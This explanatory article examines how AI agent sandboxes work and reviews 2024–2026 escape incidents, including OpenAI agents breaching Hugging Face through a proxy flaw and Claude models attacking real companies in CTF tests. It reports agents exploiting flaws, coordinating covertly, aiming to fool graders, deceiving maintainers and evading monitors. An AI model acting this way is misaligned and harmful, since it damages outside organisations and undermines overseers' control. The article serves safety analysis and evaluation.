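# How to measure whether AI agents can leave their sandboxes, and why escape stories are weak evidence

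## What is an agent's sandbox, and what counts as leaving it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line to carry out a task. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command, until it finishes or uses up its budget. When asked about a software bug, an agent opens the files, edits them and runs the tests, while a chatbot writes text for a person to copy. Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor are agents. Such tools have reached millions of users, according to *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on file systems for agents.

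Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three sources of risk from an agent that can run commands. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Or an outsider may hide instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. As a safeguard, Claude Code at first asked users to approve each step, but they approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

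The other remedy is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Containment means keeping an agent's actions inside the boundary its operators intended. A sandbox's limits hold no matter who or what is at fault. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it, among routine-looking steps, to send login credentials to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a filter had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped. Permission requests also fell by 84% when the company added a sandbox to Claude Code.

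People who test models have a further reason to use sandboxes. To find out whether a model can attack computers, they have to let it attack something, often with its usual safeguards switched off. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes sandboxes as a way to observe what models do without real-world harm. More depends on the sandbox's boundary here than in ordinary computer security. An intruder normally has to work to get any code running on a target machine, but an agent's operators give it that ability from the start, as *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out.

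### Containers, virtual machines and network restrictions

Most sandboxes combine a barrier around the running programs with a limit on network traffic. The barrier usually takes one of two forms, which differ in how they handle the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, disks and network hardware, and every other program uses them through it.

A container is a walled-off group of programs with its own view of the file system, but it shares the kernel of the machine it runs on (the host). Sharing a kernel lets containers start quickly and use few resources, but a flaw in that kernel can let code inside the container reach the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor, the program that keeps the virtual machine apart from the host. Virtual machines start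 more slowly than containers and have more overhead. Products such as gVisor offer a middle option by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel.

Anthropic uses several of these. Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for people who don't program, runs its code in a full virtual machine because Anthropic reasons that such users can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe. Marchand and colleagues write that large cloud providers typically use small virtual machines or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and many developers' own setups rely on standard Docker containers. They cite surveys that list over 200 weaknesses across the layers of software that containers depend on.

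A network restriction limits which other machines the agent can contact. Operators can cut the connection entirely, or they can permit a short list of destinations and route all traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards only what the rules allow. The test environment that OpenAI (2026) described after an incident in July let models use the network only to install software packages, through a proxy that the company hosted itself.

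Such lists can permit more than intended. In a case that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file caused Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The proxy let the traffic through because the service's address was on the approved list, and the product can't work without it. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Across its products, the company found that the hypervisor and the widely used isolation software held up, but the proxy its own engineers had written failed.

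Security specialists distinguish the weaknesses in a boundary by who knows about them:

- A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves the boundary weaker than its operators believe, such as a container that somebody started with far more privileges than its job needs. The software works as designed.
- A known vulnerability is a flaw in the software itself that somebody has already found and published. A fix usually exists, and the danger is greatest on machines whose owners haven't installed it.
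- A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so there is no fix to install.

Escaping through a common misconfiguration takes much less skill than finding a zero-day, which is original research. Marchand and colleagues estimate that a security professional with container experience would need less than half an hour to get through the common misconfigurations.

### An older worry

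Researchers worried about whether such barriers would hold before these agents existed. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy argued that careful developers will want to test a very capable AI before using it, but that the testing itself may be unsafe, because some systems would have an incentive to tamper with the test or copy themselves elsewhere. They used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system able to perform at a level comparable to humans on most cognitive tasks. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) turned the problem into engineering advice and defined containment as the barriers that stop an unsafe system from falsifying its tests, gaining resources or breaking into other computers.

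They split the work into seven subproblems: threat modelling, the trade-off between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires (alarms that detect an attempt to get out) and graceful degradation. By graceful degradation they meant using several dissimilar barriers, so that a bug in one doesn't disable the others. Only some of these subproblems are about software. An AI that persuades its operator to let it out has also left its sandbox, though Marchand and colleagues exclude that route from their benchmark.

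Babcock and colleagues made two points that still hold. They looked up the common sandboxing and virtualization products in a public database of vulnerabilities and found that every major one they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They also thought that physically disconnecting a machine from the internet would do nothing to protect the tests or the monitoring equipment from tampering. They regarded containment as a temporary tool for testing systems until developers could build ones that didn't need it. Much of their threat model concerns a smarter-than-human adversary bent on its own survival, which is a poor description of a coding agent in 2026, but the engineering questions still apply with little change.

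### Being able to leave and tending to leave

Many tests of agents' hacking skill are capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which the agent must retrieve a secret string called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual version for models. Evaluators give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that the flag is on another machine on the network, and leave it to find a way in. To test containment, Marchand and colleagues place the flag on the host, outside the container, so an agent must cross the boundary to read it. Evaluators running a CTF instruct the model to break in, so a model that does has so far followed its instructions.

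That is why researchers separate capability from propensity. Capability is what an agent can do when it is asked to and tries, and propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances without being asked. Most car owners could drive at 160 kilometres an hour if an instructor on a closed track told them to, but testing them on the track would not show how many of them do it on the way to work.

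The wording of a result usually shows whether it concerns what an agent can do or what it tends to do. For example, UK AISI's finding that advanced models reliably get through common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so" is about capability. The distinction also matters to engineers. Anthropic notes that training and instructions shape only what an agent tends to do, while a sandbox is meant to hold even if the agent tends to behave badly.

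### Three causes of a boundary crossing

A boundary crossing is any action by an agent that takes effect outside the intended boundary, whatever the cause. But what we can learn from a crossing depends a good deal on its cause.

In the first kind of case, the agent exploits a flaw in the boundary. In OpenAI's July incident, models being tested for hacking skill found and used a zero-day in the package proxy, their only permitted route out. The operators believed the barrier worked, and getting through it took work that would be considered skilled if a person had done it. Fortune (2026) fairly wrote that OpenAI's technology "escaped a sandbox".

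A boundary can also fail because nobody closed it. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet during CTF exercises and broken into the systems of three real organizations. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the environment. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. ABC News still ran much the same headline, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The Wall Street Journal wrote more precisely that Claude "didn't break out of a sandbox" but left systems that had none (quoted in McNicoll, *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacked other firms during tests, company says*).

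An opening in the sandbox explains how the models got out, but not how they behaved afterwards. Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own aims or conduct. It later put more of the blame on the models. A subsequent statement, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, lists a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" among the problems.

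The remaining cause is easy to overlook because the agent may never leave the sandbox or break a rule. It writes a file it is allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later runs what the file contains. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report that most of the weaknesses they found in four popular coding agents followed this pattern. They work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors for this handoff, so their claims about the problem's urgency call for some caution. The findings themselves look solid, since Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their tools. Google accepted two findings about its Antigravity tool as valid but lowered their severity because a developer would first have to fall for a trick or trust a poisoned project. The Next Web also described the work as an escape, in *Researchers escaped four top AI coding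 agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, but it was the researchers who escaped, using the agents to do so.

Miner (2026) makes the same division in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, a piece for school technology offices. The fourth story is a controlled study, which is a way of measuring escapes and so doesn't add a cause.

Some real cases are hard to classify. Marchand and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, recount that in 2024 OpenAI's model o1 found a misconfigured service on the machine hosting a CTF and used it to read protected files. The misconfiguration left the boundary partly open, but the model had to notice it and work out how to use it. That makes the case closer to exploiting a flaw than to crossing a boundary that nobody closed. A workable test is whether the agent had to overcome anything. Using a live internet connection takes no skill, whereas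 exploiting an over-privileged container takes some. The Cowork upload is harder to classify, since every component followed its rules and the rules were too permissive. It is probably closest to a boundary that nobody closed.

An agent can also do harm without leaving its sandbox. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test, but said that the model had not escaped its sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The model misused access it was meant to have, so a stronger sandbox with the same permissions would not have prevented those actions.

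## What happened in the best-known escape incidents?

### The o1 and Mythos Preview tests

In the best-known early case, from 2024, OpenAI's model o1 used a misconfigured service to get at protected files during a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise. The machine that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start, so the intended route to the flag didn't exist. While looking for the cause, o1 found the service and used it to get the flag. OpenAI reported the episode in the safety document it published with the model, and regarded most of what o1 did as ordinary troubleshooting. The incident happened in a single attempt and harmed nobody outside the company.

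In April 2026, Anthropic described a test that differs from all the other incidents because the model was instructed to escape. Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a locked-down computer that could reach only a few chosen services, and told it to get out and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way to the wider internet and emailed the researcher, who learned of the escape from that email. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Since the escape and the message were requested, only the posts are evidence about the model's propensity.

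### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced that somebody had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as a swarm of AI agents that carried out the whole attack autonomously. The company didn't know who was behind the agents or which model they ran on, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

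They had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a specified weakness and has to turn that weakness into a working attack. As is common in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

The most detailed outside account comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts (the full records of their runs). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were instructed to use only the specified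 weakness and warned that any other method would count as a failure. They were not asked to leave the sandbox.

According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the trouble began in early May, when the company gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files the agent couldn't fetch. The agent tried to reach them through the package proxy, the one service it could use to install software. The attempt failed, but within days other agents were leaving notes for each other on the proxy, asking for files they lacked. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time.

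Two clearer warnings followed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the proxy and made it unavailable. Investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The people leading the incident response didn't yet understand that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered.

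By the next day, agents were on the internet again, through a separate flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about, and had found a new way to leave notes on the proxy. The research model had some practice at this because part of its training took place while the earlier message board and internet route existed.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The break-in began the next day. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single machine to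 administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of linked machines).

OpenAI and METR give different explanations for why the models targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in July that the models were looking for the test solutions, and its August report still describes agents trying to cheat by finding answers online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

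METR's version fits better with its other finding that the agents had little need for an answer key. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit those flags because they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked another company for clues about this check, but as METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

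METR's figures are estimates. The transcripts were so long that its investigators had AI agents read most of them, and they caught those agents making mistakes. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for this work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR wrote that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

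OpenAI was slow to connect the break-in with its own tests. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

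The activity behind the 19 July alarm was separate, and OpenAI says it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the machine running it. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC, the agents left the container at about 16:00, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37.

### Where OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts differ

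The two companies agree on the main events and dates, but their statements are easy to misread about who caught the agents. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could suggest that it caught the break-in. In the same statement, however, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own servers. The August chronology shows that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, cut off the agents and gone public before OpenAI received the alarm of 19 July. Hugging Face says its own AI-assisted monitoring first picked up the attack.

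It is less clear how much Hugging Face's defence did to end the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. It doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

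The accounts also describe different amounts of damage. In its first notice, Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data. OpenAI's August report adds the private code repositories and a much longer list of credentials, including ones for the company's internal network and messaging system. It also says an agent modified a private code repository and proposed a change there that never went into the product. Most of this difference probably comes from the extra six weeks of investigation.

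Hugging Face initially found no evidence of tampering with public datasets, but OpenAI later described an agent repurposing a public dataset repository to store private data. This difference is harder to explain by timing alone. The statements are compatible if the agents had created that repository themselves, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

Hugging Face first guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that somebody was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model that had none. By 27 July it knew that the intruder was a frontier lab's agent, as the title of its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) shows.

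### Four incidents in a partner's test environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July. A fourth was found in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed, and Anthropic disclosed it in September. All four happened in CTF exercises built by the same partner, Irregular.

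The four incidents involved four different Claude models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. The prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and, as Anthropic acknowledged in its September account, set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. In the first three incidents, the models didn't need advanced techniques to break into the real systems. They relied on things like weak passwords and pages that required no login.

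Four of the seven runs belong to one incident. Irregular invented a target company whose name matched the web address of a real one. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company online and attacked that. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In July, Anthropic described this incident as the most serious of the three incidents in its effects, and reported that the model had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to the September account, which is worse, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

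Claude Mythos 5 did more to reach its target than any of the other models. It found the name of a nonexistent software package in the fictional company's setup instructions. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the company's systems would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it first tried to get money to buy a phone number so it could sign up for one. It eventually found an email service that didn't require a phone number.

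The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real computers ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then rejected that possibility, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

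In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, because the system it had entered had no connection with the exercise. Anthropic thought the model should have stopped sooner.

The earliest incident, in January 2026, was the last to come to light. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has published less about this case, but its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe than the others.

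None of these cases was discovered through a complaint. Before publishing its July disclosure, Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The first of the three incidents dated from April, so the activity could go undetected for months by both Anthropic and the organizations.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AISI case happened the same week as Anthropic's review. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents internet access to download tools and had turned off the filters against hacking.

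AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they shouldn't be read as 19 separate incidents.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. In a related case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

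AISI hadn't instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It said such instructions had not previously seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's network, because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI published its findings on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

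### Misconfiguration or unknown flaw?

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for interpreting them.

| Case | Did the operators ask the agent to get out? | Was the boundary closed as intended? | What let the agent through? | What did the prompt say about network and scope? | Runs involved | Who found out, and how? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | No | No, a service was open by mistake | A misconfiguration | Retrieve the flag from a target machine | 1 | OpenAI, in its own testing |
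| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Yes | Yes | A multi-step exploit | Escape and contact the researcher | 1 | The researcher, from the model's email |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (July 2026) | No | Yes towards the internet, but agents could communicate through the proxy | A zero-day in the package proxy | Use only the specified weakness | About 700 agents in the attack, out of tens of thousands launched | Hugging Face, through its monitoring; OpenAI made the link four days after the public notice |
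| Four Anthropic incidents (January to July 2026) | No | No, internet access was open by mistake | An open connection | No internet access; no limits on where to look | 7 | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts |
| UK AISI (July 2026) | No | Yes, with internet access allowed on purpose | Nothing, since no agent left the sandbox | No instruction to leave outsiders alone | 10 of 122 | AISI, through an alert about outgoing traffic |

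Misconfigured test environments explain Anthropic's four cases in the summer of 2026, but not every incident that summer, contrary to some coverage. AISI deliberately left the connection open in its tests, although some of the prompts contained errors. Misconfiguration also does not explain how OpenAI's models reached the internet in July.

Some of the evidence for an unknown flaw comes from outside OpenAI. JFrog, which makes the proxy software, confirmed that its product was the one involved. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that the notes for the repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The agents may not have used all eight to get out, because OpenAI also reported weaknesses that its models found during the later review.

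The zero-day is only part of the explanation. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the proxy, and they used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. METR adds that the software wasn't designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had learned only days earlier that agents could take over the proxy, and it restarted the tests with a rebuilt copy of the same software. It couldn't have known about the next flaw, but it had good reason to expect the agents to look for one. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

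The flaw used on 19 July, by contrast, was already public. The claim that OpenAI's agents "used a known vulnerability" may be a correct description of that episode, wrongly applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of these cases involved broken or impossible tasks, whatever the state of the sandbox boundary. The machine that o1 was supposed to attack was down, and two of Anthropic's models turned to real companies after failing to reach fictional ones. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But impossible tasks can't be the whole cause, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had everything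 it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

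## What can one incident show about an agent's abilities?

Apart from the Mythos Preview test, the incidents of 2024 and 2026 were accidents. An accident can show that an agent has an ability, but we can't tell how much it shows about that ability without knowing how secure the sandbox was and how many other runs ended without incident.

### When the boundary is open

If someone leaves a sandbox's internet connection open, a weak agent can cross the boundary about as easily as a strong one. An agent searching the network for its target may well come across something outside the sandbox. Anthropic's four incidents involved models of different ages and abilities, from an early Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5, and all of them crossed the boundary.

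Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much the state of the boundary matters. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we put the chance that a new model can beat a sound sandbox (one with no unintended openings) at 0.2. We then read a report that the model got out of its sandbox during a test. If the model has the ability, the chance of such a report is 0.9. If it doesn't, the report could still appear because the sandbox had an opening, and we put that chance at 0.6. The probability that the model has the ability is now:

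(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.27

The report therefore raises our probability that the model has the ability only from 0.20 to 0.27. If engineers had verified before the test that the boundary was sound, a model without the ability could get out only if they had missed something, so the 0.6 would fall to 0.02. The same calculation would then give 0.18 ÷ 0.196, or about 0.92.

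It may be easier to picture 100 such models, of which 20 have the ability:

| State of the boundary | Reports from the 20 models that can beat a sound sandbox | Reports from the 80 that can't | Share of reports that come from able models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked it | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Engineers have verified it | 18 | 1.6 | 92% |

The able models produce the same number of reports in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the models that got out without having the ability. A starting probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would rise to 0.60 without the check and 0.98 with it, so the check still makes a large difference.

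OpenAI's July incident is closer to the second row, because the agents had to find and exploit a flaw that the company didn't know about. But the flaw was in one piece of software and the agents shared what they found, so the incident is weaker evidence about how a single agent would do against a different barrier.

### Rare events and uncounted runs

Developers run their models very many times. If each run has a small chance *p* of producing a boundary crossing, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one crossing in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in 100,000. A single run will almost certainly produce no crossing. In 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic searched in July, the chance of at least one crossing is about 76%, and in a million runs it is over 99.9%. Someone who hears only about the run that went wrong can't tell whether the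 model does this once in ten runs or once in 100,000.

Real runs often aren't independent, so a large number of them is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Four of the six runs that Anthropic disclosed in July were repeats of one exercise, and all four attacked the same real company. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but one agent's discovery could help all the others, so they don't count as 700 separate demonstrations of skill.

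To turn an incident into a rate, we also need to know how many runs people searched to find it. In Anthropic's case, that number changed within weeks. The company first used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which staff came across while collecting material for METR.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and helper agents that other agents had started. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar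 or worse severity.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the models had done nothing differently and the count of bad runs had gone up by one. Neither rate is a good measure of what Claude tends to do, because many of those transcripts gave it no opportunity to reach the internet. It would be more useful to divide by the number of runs in which the connection was open, but Anthropic doesn't give that number in either account.

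The number of incidents is also uncertain, because AI reviewers have to do most of the reading at this scale and the transcripts can mislead them. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic used a different system for its big search, which did find this incident, but the result shows how such a search could miss a serious case.

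### Leaving by mistake

An agent can also cross a boundary because it is confused. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) reports a clear example, found while studying a different question. The paper tests "empowerment", a measure of how strongly an agent's actions influence the situations it reaches later, as a way to estimate general ability without setting goals. One test environment was WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on simulated websites, including a copy of the discussion site Reddit.

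Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had an empowerment score close to those of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3. It had left the simulation in 43 of 106 runs (40.6%), more than double the rate of any other model tested, most often for the real Reddit. Browsing the real web raised its score but didn't help it with its tasks. The agents had a command for opening any web address, so leaving took no skill.

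Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking" in their main text, but in an appendix they attribute it to frequent confusion between the copy and the real site. The second explanation seems better. About a fifth of the visits they counted as external went to a blank browser page, which suggests the agent was lost. Ranking the four models by how often they left the sandbox would have put Qwen first.

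Confusion also played a part in Anthropic's January incident, which involved a much more capable model, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task eight times in all, but the command didn't work because of a misconfiguration on Anthropic's side. It started exploring only after that, and found its way to a real company's machine. It gained administrator access there with a password it found in a file, so the incident is some evidence of hacking ability, but the model left its intended environment after its own mistake and a broken exit command.

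### One transcript, several readings

Even with a complete transcript, it can be hard to say what happened. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and called that belief arguably reasonable. Two of the three models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning, which supported this explanation. By September the company had withdrawn the claim, saying it should not have made such strong statements about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

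Much of the evidence for the new reading concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. So it could recognize the signs but mostly explained them away or ignored them. In five places it also remarked that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, though none of these steps was harmful in itself.

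Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. To check whether the model instead knew the internet was real and wrote otherwise, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Some of these described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing out an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may have simply described the text. The company treats these results as weak evidence, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the findings meant.

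The two readings imply quite different abilities, though the harm to outsiders was the same under both. If Mythos 5 was honestly mistaken, it was bad at telling a real network from a simulated one during a long task. If it was pretending, it was good at telling them apart and at hiding that it had done so.

The same doubts apply to reassuring incidents. In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped once it recognized that its target was real, though the company warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers later re-ran the model from that point, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs.

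### The comparison with ape-language research

A year before these incidents, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticized AI safety research for relying on striking stories. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), is about "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. It doesn't discuss sandbox escapes, but many of its objections apply to them too. It compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

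The most famous of these apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught 132 signs of American Sign Language. On first seeing a swan, Washoe signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that a chimpanzee could combine words to make new meanings. But the researchers had picked out the impressive signs from a great many, without working out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance.

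The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could learn language. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and asked for an orange over and over. After Terrace published these results, funding for the field collapsed.

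Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in a well-known story about OpenAI's GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), and pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. Omissions like these matter for escape stories too, because a person's hints or help can account for much of what looks like an agent's skill.

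They explain why replication matters with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and one call isn't enough to tell which. They recommend that researchers publish such examples with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. Their institute later did much of this in its report on the July tests, which gave the number of runs for each model as well as the alarming details.

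They also concede that the comparison with chimpanzees has limits. AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, and a study that waits for every possible control may come out too late to be useful.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic (introduced in his 2024 talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*), was involved in several of the studies the paper criticizes. He welcomed the paper and agreed that researchers need controls and repeatable measurements to support claims about how likely a failure is. He objected to its criticism of words like "believe" and "want", which he considers the most appropriate way to describe how models behave. He also thought the early ape research might have been closer to the truth than the paper suggests.

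Hubinger's point that the standard of evidence depends on the claim is useful for judging escape stories. We learn almost nothing from a study of propensity without a control, because researchers can easily get a model to do nearly anything by instructing it to. One demonstration can be enough to show capability if the behaviour is so sophisticated that only a capable model could have produced it, although researchers can easily overestimate its sophistication. One failure is also enough to disprove a safety claim of the form "the model always follows its rules".

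### What one case can establish

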